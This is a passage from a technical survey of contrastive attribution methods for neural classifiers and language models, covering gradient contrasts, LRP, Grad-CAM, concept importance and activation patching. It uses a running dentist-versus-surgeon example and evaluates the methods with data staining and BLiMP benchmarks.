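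Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured how much saturation can impair gradient-based attribution. They fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, so they knew which training documents it had learned each fact from, and then tried to find those documents by comparing gradients. The usual training loss, −log p, has a gradient that vanishes as p approaches 1. They replaced it with the negative log-odds of the correct token against all the others, whose gradient doesn't vanish there. In one setting, this change alone raised the proportion of correct documents found from 0.01 to 0.35. Also keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document raised it to 1.00. The experiment concerns training documents rather than input words, but the gradient flattens for the same reason.

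### The foil inside an ordinary explanation

Many attribution methods use gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to small changes in the input. If the output is the log-probability of the fact, its gradient is already a mixture of contrasts:

∇ log p_fact = Σ_s p_s (∇z_fact − ∇z_s)

Each term in the sum over all classes s is the gradient of the margin between the fact and class s, weighted by the probability of s. The term for the fact itself is zero. Wang and Wang prove the result in a slightly different form. They take the explanation of the fact's logit and subtract a weighted sum of the explanations of all other logits. The weights are the probabilities the other classes would have if the fact were not an option. This difference equals the gradient of the fact's probability up to a positive factor, so the two produce the same heatmap. Wang and Wang extend the proof to Grad-CAM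 and several other methods. The gradient of the log-odds used by Yu and colleagues is exactly this weighted contrast.

In the dentist example, the weights are about 0.99995 for "surgeon" and 0.00005 for "accountant". Anyone who explains the probability of "dentist" by its gradient is therefore explaining why "dentist" rather than "surgeon", even without mentioning a foil. This fits what Jacovi and colleagues found in the natural language inference errors they examined. The non-contrastive highlight agreed with one of the contrastive ones, usually the one whose foil was the correct label, and they suggest that the non-contrastive highlight may have an implicit foil. The formula shows that this foil is the runner-up, at least for gradients.

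For larger changes, the runner-up may not be the only relevant foil. In the example, removing the medical feature shifts probability only to "accountant", even though that class has negligible weight in the gradient. The gradient describes the classifier near the original text, but removing a feature can be a large enough change to make a previously improbable class competitive.

Wang and Wang tested the weighted contrast on a classifier of 200 bird species, using images in which the second most probable species had a probability above 0.1. On average, this runner-up held 0.29 of the combined probability of the top two species. They then blurred everything except the regions that Grad-CAM had marked as favouring the runner-up. Its share rose to 0.41 with heatmaps for its logit alone and to 0.78 with contrastive heatmaps. The reproducibility review obtained 0.46 and 0.76. Its heatmaps looked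 different from the originals, which it attributes to undocumented choices in how the original study drew them.

Another of their experiments provides weaker evidence. Wang and Wang nudged the pixels of ImageNet photographs in the direction of each explanation, and the weighted contrast raised the probability of the correct class most. But the weighted contrast points along the gradient of that probability, so small steps along it are bound to raise the probability efficiently. The result confirms the identity but is little evidence of how well the explanation serves a reader.

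With only two classes, the foil is always the other class and the fact's share is its probability. The contrastive effect of removing any word then equals the ordinary fall in probability. Explanations of a single logit can still differ, because the shift by a common vector remains possible. Wang and Wang note that a two-class softmax behaves like a sigmoid with weights w_1 − w_2, and that neither w_1 nor w_2 alone explains the decision. Contrastive and ordinary explanations can therefore agree in a study of two-class tasks even if they would differ with more classes.

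### Bias terms and several foils

Jacovi and colleagues write the logits as Wh, but linear layers often add a bias, a fixed number for each class that does not depend on the input. The margin then becomes u·h + b_fact − b_foil. The projection still preserves this margin as long as the biases stay in the calculation, but the sign of u·h no longer determines which of the two classes scores higher. If "surgeon" had a bias of 2, the margin in the example would be −1 and the classifier would output "surgeon", even though u·h is still 1. No word in the biography accounts for those two points, so a full explanation of the margin has to list the bias difference separately.

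For several foils, Jacovi and colleagues suggest projecting h into a subspace that contains the features of all the other classes. Projecting onto the space spanned by all the relevant contrastive directions preserves each of their margins, for the same reason as with a single direction. In the dentist example, the directions against "surgeon" and "accountant" span a plane, and the projection of h onto it is about (3.32, 1.05, 0.05). The logits become 7.68, 6.68 and −3.32, and all three probabilities stay the same. When every other class is a foil, the projection leaves the output probabilities unchanged, so the contrast again has to come from the score.

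A natural score is the fact's probability divided by the total probability of the fact and all the chosen foils. When the foils are all the other classes, this score is the fact's ordinary probability. Removing the medical feature then has an effect of 0.07, between the 0 it has against "surgeon" alone and the 0.12 it has against "accountant" alone. Probable foils influence the score most, and a word that favours the fact over one foil but not another can seem unimportant.

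Using only the most probable foil also has a drawback. When Wang and Wang contrast the top two classes with each other, each heatmap is the negative of the other, since swapping fact and foil only reverses the sign of u. In one of their bird images, the head supports the most probable species, the groove-billed ani, but it supports the third most probable, the shiny cowbird, even more. This shows up in the weighted contrast but not in the contrast with the runner-up. Wang and Wang say their scheme works for any subset of classes, though their main experiments focus on the two or three most probable ones.

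## Tracing the difference between two outcomes back through the network

Masking a word shows how much the logit margin changes, but not how the network computes the margin. Other methods start from the margin and divide it among the words, the pixels or the internal parts of the network. Below the last layer, these methods cannot use the fixed contrastive direction u.

### A direction that changes with the text

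One more layer in the dentist example shows why. Suppose two entries of h come from an earlier layer with entries called "oral" and "surgery", each 1 if the biography contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. The operating entry of h copies "surgery", and the teeth entry is

teeth = max(0, 4·oral + 4·surgery − 6)

The ReLU function, max(0, …), replaces negative values with zero and is a common source of non-linearity in networks. A biography with both words has teeth = 2 and operating = 1, so the margin of "dentist" over "surgeon" is still 1.

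At the last layer, the direction is (0, 1, −1) for every biography. In the earlier layer, its counterpart is the gradient of the margin, which gives how fast the margin changes with each entry. When both words are present, the gradient is 4 for "oral" and 4 − 1 = 3 for "surgery". When only "surgery" is present, the ReLU outputs zero and still does after small changes to the entries, so the gradient is 0 for "oral" and −1 for "surgery". "Surgery" therefore supports "dentist" in the first biography and "surgeon" in the second, so no fixed direction can describe both.

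A gradient can also be inaccurate within a single biography. Based on the gradient, deleting "oral" should lower the margin by 4, but the ReLU reaches zero halfway, so the margin falls by only 2. The methods below differ mainly in how they handle nonlinear steps like this ReLU.

### Gradients and erasure

Yin and Neubig adapted three existing scores to the choice of the next token in a language model. Each input token enters the model as a list of numbers, its embedding x_i. With logits as the model's output, the gradient they use is

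g(x_i) = ∇(z_fact − z_foil), taken with respect to x_i

and the three scores for token i are:

- contrastive gradient norm: the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g(x_i)
- contrastive gradient × input: g(x_i)·x_i
- contrastive erasure: the margin for the full input minus the margin after setting x_i to zero

The gradient norm is never negative, so a high score shows that the choice is sensitive to the token but not which outcome the token favours. The other two scores are positive when the token supports the fact over the foil and negative when it supports the foil over the fact. Erasure is close to the contrastive effect of the 2021 method, but it measures the fall in the margin instead of the fall in the fact's share.

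For gradient × input and erasure, the contrastive score is the fact's score minus the foil's. The contrastive gradient norm is instead the norm of the difference between the two gradients, so a token that strongly raises both logits can have a large norm for each outcome but a contrastive norm near zero.

One backward pass through the network gives the gradient scores of all tokens for one foil, and each new foil needs another pass. Erasure needs a separate run for each token, but the same runs can be used for any number of foils.

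Yin and Neubig use the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking", to show how a foil changes the explanation. Ordinary gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the token just before the prediction, here "from", which mainly rules out words that don't end in "-ing". With "crying" as the foil, the explanation highlights "dog", and with "walking" it highlights "stop".

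### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, passes a score called relevance backwards one layer at a time. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among the units that feed into it. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that in the strict form of LRP, the relevance in every layer adds up to the logit being explained.

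The rule for dividing relevance determines the result. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, mostly use the z⁺ rule:

R_i = Σ_j [x_i w_ij⁺ / Σ_k x_k w_kj⁺] R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of unit j in the layer above, x_i is the activity of unit i, and w_ij⁺ is the weight between them if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit in the layer below receives relevance in proportion to its positive contribution.

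To explain a margin instead of a logit, one can start from the products u_i·h_i, which in the dentist example are 2 for teeth and −1 for operating. The z⁺ rule divides the 2 equally between "oral" and "surgery" and passes the −1 to "surgery", so "oral" gets 1 and "surgery" gets 0. The four methods give different scores for the same biography:

| Method | "oral" | "surgery" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
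| Gradient norm | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Gradient × input | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Erasure | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| LRP with the z⁺ rule | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the LRP scores add up to the margin of 1, but that doesn't make LRP the most accurate method. Deleting "surgery" lowers the margin by 1, yet LRP gives the word a relevance of zero. The scores measure different things, and a relevance of zero can result from support and opposition that cancel out. Another LRP rule, which Gu and colleagues describe as equivalent to gradient × input, would give scores of 4 and 3 here.

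Gu and colleagues turned to contrast because ordinary LRP gave nearly the same heatmap for every class. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the heatmap for each class marked both animals. They attribute this to the ReLUs and the pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each region. Both determine which units can receive relevance, regardless of the class being explained.

Their remedy, contrastive LRP, computes a second heatmap for an opposite of the class and subtracts it:

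R_contrastive = max(0, R − R_opposite)

Gu and colleagues construct the opposite of a class in two ways. One spreads the class's score evenly over all the other classes. The other reverses the sign of the class's weights in the last layer, which under the z⁺ rule sends relevance through the connections that originally counted against the class. In both cases the question is "why zebra rather than not zebra?", with no named foil. The maximum also removes negative values, so the map never shows evidence against the class. They concede that explanations for similar classes remain similar, which is where a named foil would help most.

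Spreading the score evenly can also assign relevance to the wrong input. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) gives a small example in which this happens because the penalties from two other classes cancel the relevance of the right hidden unit. Gu and colleagues cut the time to compute one LRP heatmap from 30 seconds on a processor to 0.18 seconds on a graphics card, but the contrastive version needs two heatmaps.

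LRP needed new rules for transformers, the networks behind current language models, because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Some early versions for transformers did not pass relevance through the feed-forward blocks at all. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, has rules for attention and normalization. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes an efficient form of AttnLRP as the input times a modified gradient, in which special rules replace the usual derivatives at the non-linear steps. This form therefore takes about as much computation as gradient × input, with one backward pass for all tokens.

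*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies AttnLRP to the margin between a wrong token that a model produced and a token that would have corrected its response. The wrong token is the fact, so positive scores mark input that pushed the model towards the error, and negative scores input that favoured the correct token. AttnLRP relaxes strict conservation, so the scores need not add up to the margin.

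Tan and colleagues also trace how relevance flows between the hidden representations of neighbouring layers, which takes much more computation. A single backward pass gives the relevance of each representation but not where that relevance came from. The naive way to find out is to run a separate pass for each representation, and a prompt of 12,000 tokens has 12,000 of them in every layer. They make this manageable by processing many representations in one batch and dropping those with little relevance.

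### What contrastive Grad-CAM back-propagates

Grad-CAM explains an image classifier using its last convolutional layer, which produces coarse maps of where different patterns occur in the image. It computes the gradient of a class score with respect to these maps, averages the gradient over each map to get that map's weight, and adds up the weighted maps.

Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, keep this procedure but replace the class score with a loss between the predicted class and the foil. For classifiers they use cross-entropy, the usual training loss, computed as if the foil were the correct label. The quantity they back-propagate is therefore −log p_foil, not the logit margin. Its gradient is a mixture of margins:

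−∇ log p_foil = Σ_s p_s (∇z_s − ∇z_foil)

Each class s contributes its margin over the foil, weighted by the probability of s. A positive value in the heatmap marks a region that lowers the foil's probability, regardless of which other class becomes more probable.

In the dentist example, with "surgeon" as the foil, almost all of the gradient comes from the margin of "dentist" over "surgeon", and the heatmap would match one for that margin. With "accountant" as the foil, "dentist" has a weight of 0.73 and "surgeon" 0.27, so the answer to "why dentist rather than accountant?" is mixed with the answer to "why surgeon rather than accountant?". This mixture matters little when the model is confident, but the predictions people want explained are often uncertain.

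In one published example, the heatmap explaining why the network chose spoonbill rather than flamingo marks the bird's neck. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, most of the 999 possible foils in ImageNet give much the same map, centred on the dog's face. Choosing a similar breed, the boxer, as the foil moves the emphasis to the snout. Each foil requires one backward pass.

Prabhushankar and colleagues also apply the method to a network that predicts image quality, asking, for instance, why it gave 0.58 rather than 0.75. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction P and the foil Q, and its gradient is 2(P − Q)∇P. For a single prediction, changing the foil can therefore only rescale the heatmap or reverse its sign. Their heatmaps for 0.75 and 1 do differ, probably because the network scores an image in patches, each with its own distance from the foil.

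### Splitting the margin by layer and head

In a transformer, the final representation of a token is a sum. It starts as the token's embedding, and every layer adds the output of an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and of a feed-forward block (MLP). Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, use this to divide a logit among the parts that wrote to the sum. Subtracting the foil's logit gives the same division for the margin:

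margin = u·(embedding) + Σ_l u·(attention output of layer l) + Σ_l u·(MLP output of layer l)

The same u now applies to every layer's output, because each output is added to the final sum unchanged. A positive term means that the block's output raises the fact relative to the foil. An attention block's output is a sum over its heads, which are units that run in parallel, and over the positions they read from, so its term can be divided further by head and by position.

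This avoids the problem with u only because the terms measure something different: what each part adds directly to the final representation, not its influence on later parts. In GPT-2 Small, for example, certain heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal that reduces later heads' attention to one of two names, and the later heads then copy the other name into the output. A direct division attributes most of the difference to the heads that copy. It also takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attended to particular tokens.

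The representation at a given position also comes to contain information from tokens other than the one that started there. ALTI-Logit, Ferrando and colleagues' full method, estimates what proportion of each representation comes from each input token. It assumes that every representation is a weighted average of those in the layer before, and multiplies the weights through the layers. In their illustration, where the model predicts "time", the representations at two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits. The token "upon" makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second, so it receives 10·½ + 4·¼ = 6.

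The division into blocks is exact once the scaling in the normalization layers is fixed, but the assignment to tokens depends on the averaging assumption. Only the attention terms are assigned to tokens, so the token scores leave out the MLPs' contributions. The method needs no backward pass, but it uses mixing weights for every pair of positions in every layer, so the number of weights grows with the square of the input's length.

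### Contrastive concept importance

Concepts are sometimes more useful units than words or pixels. For example, a heatmap on a dog's head does not show whether the ears or the colour mattered. The 2021 method can test only concepts that an analyst has thought of and annotated, whereas *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) extracts the concepts automatically and then divides the margin among them.

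They first collect the activations that images of one class produce in the penultimate layer of a classifier and arrange them as the rows of a matrix A. Non-negative matrix factorization then looks for two smaller matrices, neither with negative entries, whose product comes close to A:

minimize ½‖A − CVᵀ‖², with C ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0

Each column of V is a concept vector v_i, and the entries of C give the amount of each concept in each image. Because the entries of both matrices are non-negative, concepts can only be added together, so they tend to resemble parts or textures. Visser and colleagues use ten concepts per class. For a new image, they keep V fixed and find the non-negative amounts c_1, …, c_10 that best reconstruct its activation as c_1v_1 + … + c_10v_10. People can work out what a concept stands for by looking at the image crops that contain the most of it.

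The quantity to explain is M(c), the logit margin that the classifier computes from the reconstructed activation. They divide it by integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input. With a baseline of zero, meaning that no concept is present, concept i scores

score_i = c_i ∫₀¹ ∂M(αc)/∂c_i dα

A positive score means the concept supports the fact over the foil, and a negative score means the opposite. Visser and colleagues preferred signed scores to the variance-based scores common in earlier work on concepts, which are never negative and so cannot show which outcome a concept supports.

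If only linear steps follow the layer, as is usual after the penultimate one, the gradient is constant along the path and the formula reduces to

score_i = c_i (u·v_i)

This is again a list of products like u_i·h_i, but with concepts in place of single entries of h. The scores add up to the reconstructed margin, apart from any difference in bias. Since c_i is never negative, a concept's score has the same sign in every image for a given pair of classes, and only its size varies. Once the concepts are available, switching to a new foil takes hardly any computation.

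The method also divides each score into the concept's effect on the fact's logit, P_i, and its effect on the foil's logit with the sign reversed, Q_i, so that score_i = P_i + Q_i. A positive Q_i means that the concept suppresses the foil. The dentist example works here too, because h = (3, 2, 1) is exactly twice a "dental practice" concept (1, 1, 0) plus once an "operating theatre" concept (1, 0, 1):

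| Concept | Foil | P_i | Q_i | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dental practice | surgeon | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Operating theatre | surgeon | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Dental practice | accountant | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Operating theatre | accountant | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The dental concept is largely shared evidence when the alternative is "surgeon", since it raises both logits, but when the alternative is "accountant" it raises one logit and lowers the other.

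Visser and colleagues found a similar pattern for beagles. When they compared the beagle with the English foxhound, which the classifier often confuses with it, several important concepts raised both logits, so their effects on the difference partly cancelled. One concept in the beagle set counted strongly towards the foxhound. More of the concepts counted clearly towards the beagle when the comparison was with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which is less easily confused with it.

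The division into P_i and Q_i is less reliable than the score itself, because adding the same vector to every class's weights changes both parts without changing any probability. With the vector (−2, 0, 4) from the earlier example, the dental concept has P_i = 2 and Q_i = 0 against "surgeon", so it looks like evidence for "dentist" alone, although its score is still 2. This follows from the algebra and is not in the paper. If the average of the class weights is close to zero, as it may be in practice, P_i and Q_i describe the effect on each class relative to the average class.

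The reconstruction also introduces error, because M(c) is the margin of an approximate activation. Visser and colleagues advise against relying on the exact size of the scores, but report that deletion tests support their ranking and signs. They also derive the concepts only from images of the fact's class, so the explanation may miss features that appear only in images of the foil.

### When an intervention creates its own pathway

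The scores above describe a network without changing its internal state. Another approach is to change the activation along a chosen direction in an earlier layer and see whether the margin responds. In activation patching along a direction v of length 1, the researcher runs the network on input B but gives its activation the component along v that it had on input A:

patched activation = a_B + (v·a_A − v·a_B) v

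Distributed alignment search learns such directions. According to *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the search adjusts the directions until patching along them changes the output in the way a hypothesis about the network predicts.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a successful patch does not prove that the network uses the patched direction. Their smallest example turns an input x into three hidden units (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The first unit is disconnected, meaning that it cannot affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero. Patching from an input of 3 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output becomes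 3, the same as for an input of 3. The patch has this effect because it uses the difference in the disconnected unit to activate the dormant one, although neither contributes to the output when the network runs normally.

The researchers found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. In a typical prompt, Mary and John visit a shop, and the text stops just before naming the person John gave some milk to. The model continues with "Mary", and the researchers looked for a direction that encodes which name came first. They measured success by how much the margin between the two names fell. A fall of more than 100% means that the model favors the wrong name on average.

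| What they patched in layer 8 | Fall in the margin | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the layer's output | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, while patching the entire MLP activation slightly helped the model give the right answer. Most of the direction's effect disappeared after removing the part of it that cannot affect the MLP's output. The MLP maps 3,072 hidden units to only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions have no effect on the output. The direction in the layer's output passed the same check.

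In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part. They argue that the test would also reject the third unit of the small network, because patching along its connected part keeps only 20% of the effect, even though everyone agrees that this unit carries the signal.

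That figure depends on the length used for the connected part. This part is shorter than the original direction, and Wu and colleagues insert it into the formula without rescaling it. When it is rescaled to length 1, as patching requires, it has the full effect. But the same is true of the misleading direction, so the test cannot distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the two directions. They reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

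The objections to the GPT-2 experiment are stronger. Wu and colleagues regard a direction that flips 4% of predictions as a failure to find anything. They note that the margin can fall by half without changing behaviour, for example when a probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Several components often share a task, so three that each removed half of the margin would together reverse the answer. The two groups agree on where the information is, since Wu and colleagues also found it in the output of layer 8 and hardly at all in the MLP. It is safer to patch the whole component as well, and to doubt the result if one direction has a much larger effect than the component that contains it.

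The objection also applies to how the 2021 method removes concepts, though neither paper discusses this. In the earlier example, removing the "health care" concept, the sum of the medical and teeth entries, lowered the margin over "surgeon" by 2.5. The medical entry accounted for 1.5 of that fall, even though it has no weight in this margin, because its value affected how much the removal changed the teeth entry, which does have weight.

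### Decoding a changed representation

Some methods move an image's code in a generative model towards another class and decode the result into a new image. This gives a counterfactual explanation rather than a division of the margin. *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2020) searches for a nearby code whose image an existing classifier puts in a different class, with penalties for removing attributes and for adding more than necessary. The user does not choose the foil, because the search accepts any other class. *VAE-CE* (Poels and Menkovski, 2021) allows a named foil. It picks a typical example of that class and changes the original's code into the example's in steps, each meant to alter one concept. However, it explains only the classifier built into its own model, and for n differing dimensions it searches a graph of 2ⁿ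 intermediate states. Decoding lets people see the change and helps to avoid the unnatural activations that patching can produce, but the explanation can show only what the generative model has learned to generate.

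## Tests in which the right answer is known

Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody knows what a real network relied on. Some experiments avoid this problem by planting a cue in the training data or choosing sentences in which a rule of grammar makes one word decisive. An explanation is then right if it ranks that cue or word first.

### A planted word

Jacovi and colleagues planted their cue by data staining, a technique that Sippy, Bansal and Weld introduced in 2020. They used MultiNLI, a natural language inference dataset of sentence pairs labeled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. In each of three experiments, they chose one class and added a particular word, the stain, to the start of the second sentence (the hypothesis) in all its pairs. They added a different word to the start of all other hypotheses. They then fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large on the marked data.

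| Marked class | Its prefix | Prefix of the other two classes | Explanations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | Indeed, | Though, | 98.45% |
| contradiction | No, | Indeed, | 96.9% |
| neutral | Though, | And, | 96.1% |

The correct explanation depends on the foil. Suppose entailment is the marked class and the model labels "Though, that's the World League that you can join" as neutral. "Though," is a reason for neutral rather than entailment, but it can't be a reason for neutral rather than contradiction, because contradictions also start with "Though,". An explanation passes if it ranks the prefix first when the marked class is the fact or the foil, and ranks some other word of the hypothesis first otherwise.

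Jacovi and colleagues masked the prefix in 10% of the training data to get the models used to inputs without it. All three models exceeded 97% accuracy on stained test data, compared with 90.1% for a model fine-tuned on ordinary MultiNLI, which indicates that the three had learned to use the prefix. The pass rates in the table come from 1,000 randomly chosen instances per model. Since 98.45% of 1,000 is not a whole number, Jacovi and colleagues presumably counted the two foils of each instance separately.

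The paper gives no pass rate for non-contrastive explanations, but they could pass at most two-thirds of the checks if the three classes are equally common. A non-contrastive explanation names the same word for both foils. When the fact is the marked class, naming the prefix passes both checks. When the fact is another class, one check requires the prefix and the other forbids it, so a single answer passes exactly one. The contrastive scores are well above two-thirds, so the method does respond to the foil. However, a non-contrastive method is bound to lose this comparison because the checks depend on the foil, and its score would not show how well it finds the reasons for a label when no foil is given.

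In about a third of the checks, the method passes if it ranks any word other than the prefix first. The neutral-stained model would have passed about 88% of these even if all its errors fell among them. But this is a weak requirement, because it doesn't test whether the word ranked first was the right one.

In a second test, Jacovi and colleagues masked the prefix and compared the two foils. The contrastive effect should be larger when the foil is the marked class, and it was in all six cases:

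| Marked class | Fact | Effect against the marked class | Effect against the other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | contradiction | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| entailment | neutral | 0.101 | 0.002 |
| contradiction | entailment | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| contradiction | neutral | 0.067 | 0.003 |
| neutral | entailment | 0.106 | 0.007 |
| neutral | contradiction | 0.079 | 0.007 |

The effects are small for a word that reveals the answer, probably because the sentences contain the same information and the models learned from the masked training examples to classify without the prefix. The two smallest effects against the marked class are for entailment against contradiction, which are opposites and so should be the easiest pair to tell apart from the sentences alone.

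Staining shows that the method can find a conspicuous cue. The prefix is always the first word and identifies its class perfectly, whereas real evidence is often spread over several words that favour the fact over each foil to different degrees. A harder version could plant two overlapping cues, or one that only sometimes indicates the right class. The test also provides no evidence that the projection helps, since the contrastive effect is the same without it.

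### Words that grammar makes decisive

Yin and Neubig used grammar to identify the evidence, without altering the training data. Their sentences come from *BLiMP* (2019), a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair are nearly identical, but only one is acceptable. In "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", for example, the verb has to agree with "sketch". After the model reads "A sketch of lights", the fact is "doesn't" and the foil is "don't". A good explanation should rank "sketch" above "lights".

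Yin and Neubig wrote rules that find the decisive word automatically for five kinds of phenomenon:

| Phenomenon | Acceptable and unacceptable continuation | Decisive word |
|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | Katherine can't help herself / himself | Katherine |
| Argument structure | Amanda was respected by some waitresses / picture | respected |
| Determiner-noun agreement | Phillip was lifting this mouse / mice | this |
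| Negative polarity | Even these trucks have often / ever slowed | Even |
| Subject-verb agreement | A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear | sketch |

They write that these cover 12 of the BLiMP sets, though their full results list 11. They tested the contrastive and ordinary versions of gradient norm, gradient × input and erasure on GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion).

One of the three measures is the mean reciprocal rank, which gives an explanation a score of 1 if it ranks the decisive word first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on, then averages these scores. Ranking the words at random still yields 0.58 on GPT-2 and 0.59 on GPT-Neo, because the prompts are only a few words long.

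| Method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gradient × input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The contrastive version is better in all six comparisons, but only by 0.02 to 0.07, and contrastive gradient × input on GPT-Neo does no better than chance. The results are similar on the second measure, which counts how many words an explanation ranks above the decisive one. For erasure on GPT-Neo, the contrastive version lowers this count from 1.17 to 0.92.

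The third measure adds up the scores of the decisive words. Contrast does not always improve the result, and it lowers the result for gradient × input on GPT-2 from 0.25 to 0.15. Ferrando and colleagues left this measure out of their evaluation because it favours gradient norm, whose scores are never negative.

The averages combine phenomena with very different results. On GPT-2, contrast raises the reciprocal rank of gradient × input from 0.47 to 0.79 when the choice is between "herself" and "himself". When the decisive determiner comes directly before the noun, as in "this mouse", contrast lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.60. When an adjective separates the determiner from the noun, contrast raises the score from 0.35 to 0.48.

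Ordinary gradient × input tends to favour the last word, so its near-perfect score on "this mouse" may be partly luck. This tendency doesn't explain why contrastive erasure scores only 0.36 on the same sentences, below the 0.45 of a random ranking. Contrastive erasure scores 0.81 on GPT-Neo, so the method doesn't fail on every model.

Yin and Neubig also found that contrast tends to help more when the decisive word is further from the prediction. On GPT-2, the correlation between distance and improvement is 0.84 for gradient × input, 0.73 for gradient norm and 0.62 for erasure. On GPT-Neo, the correlations for the two gradient methods are weaker, and the one for erasure is −0.51. They conclude that contrastive explanations better capture decisions that need longer-range context, but the average distances range only from one to about four words. The positive correlations could also arise if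 ordinary methods tend to favour the last word, since this would help them at a distance of one and hurt them at greater distances.

Ferrando and colleagues repeated the test with their own method, ALTI-Logit, on six models from the GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM families. They also added two datasets. In one, nouns of the wrong number come between the subject and the verb. In the other, the model must complete a sentence with the right name. ALTI-Logit and its simpler variant consistently ranked the decisive words higher than contrastive gradients and erasure did. In one example, where GPT-2 Small must choose between "has" and "have", both gradient methods and erasure missed the subject, "report", and gave conflicting explanations. So the choice of attribution method can matter even when the foil is the same.

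The *BLiMP* benchmark generates its sentences from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises their low structural diversity and implausible meanings. Yin and Neubig note that the software used to find the decisive words makes some errors, so some explanations may score lower even though they name the right word.

### Does the model use the intended cue?

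Both tests assume that the model relies on the cue the experimenter has in mind. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that finding a cue in the data does not establish that models use it. If a model relies on something else, a faithful explanation will fail the test, and an unfaithful one that matches the experimenter's expectations will pass.

The assumption is weakest for *BLiMP*, because a rule of grammar describes what makes a sentence acceptable, and a model can choose the acceptable word without using that rule. *NormXLogit* (2024), which reuses the test, more cautiously calls the benchmark "a strong prior" about which word should drive the prediction. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two of the subject-verb sets because the rule can miss relevant words. In "Many people have hidden away", both "many" and "people" show that the verb should be plural, but the rule accepts only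 "people".

Yin and Neubig partly address the issue by separating the cases in which GPT-2 prefers the acceptable word from those in which it doesn't. The contrastive version of every method is better on every measure in the first group, but the results are mixed in the second, where contrastive erasure on average ranks the decisive word lower than ordinary erasure does. This would be expected if the model neglected the decisive word in the sentences it got wrong, but it may also have neglected that word in sentences it got right.

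Staining makes the assumption safer, since accuracy would hardly have risen from 90% to above 97% if the models had ignored the prefix. But these accuracies are averages, and a model can use the prefix for difficult pairs and the sentences for easy ones. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not make the best use of the stain in every case. In some of the 1.55% to 3.9% of checks that failed, the explanation may therefore have been correct because the prefix played little part in the decision.

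An experiment in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) shows how wrong an apparently secure answer key can be. Language models had to infer a rule from a list of examples. In one task, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", so the rule could be to add two letters or to double them. A single further example, "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. The model must then complete "i". The fact is the answer under the correct rule, "iii", and the foil is the answer under the rival rule, "ii". An explanation counts as right if it gives the decisive example the highest score.

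They fine-tuned six models from the Llama-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral families to solve five tasks of this kind, then tested them, leaving out all wrong answers. Contrastive erasure generally did best, as one would expect in a test built around an indispensable example. With Gemma-2-2B, it found the decisive example 92% of the time in the task above, but only 50% to 56% in the other four.

To find out why, Ye and colleagues removed the decisive example and checked the model's answers. The model often used a default rule. In one task, the prompt could mean either "choose the letter in a certain position" or "choose the odd letter out". Without the decisive example, the model was right 98% of the time when the first rule was correct and 0.5% of the time when the second was. Each rule was correct in half of the questions, so the model didn't need the decisive example in about half of them, and erasing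 it there could hardly change the answer. Many of erasure's apparent mistakes are therefore errors in the answer key, because the model's answer came from a built-in bias that no word of the prompt can represent.

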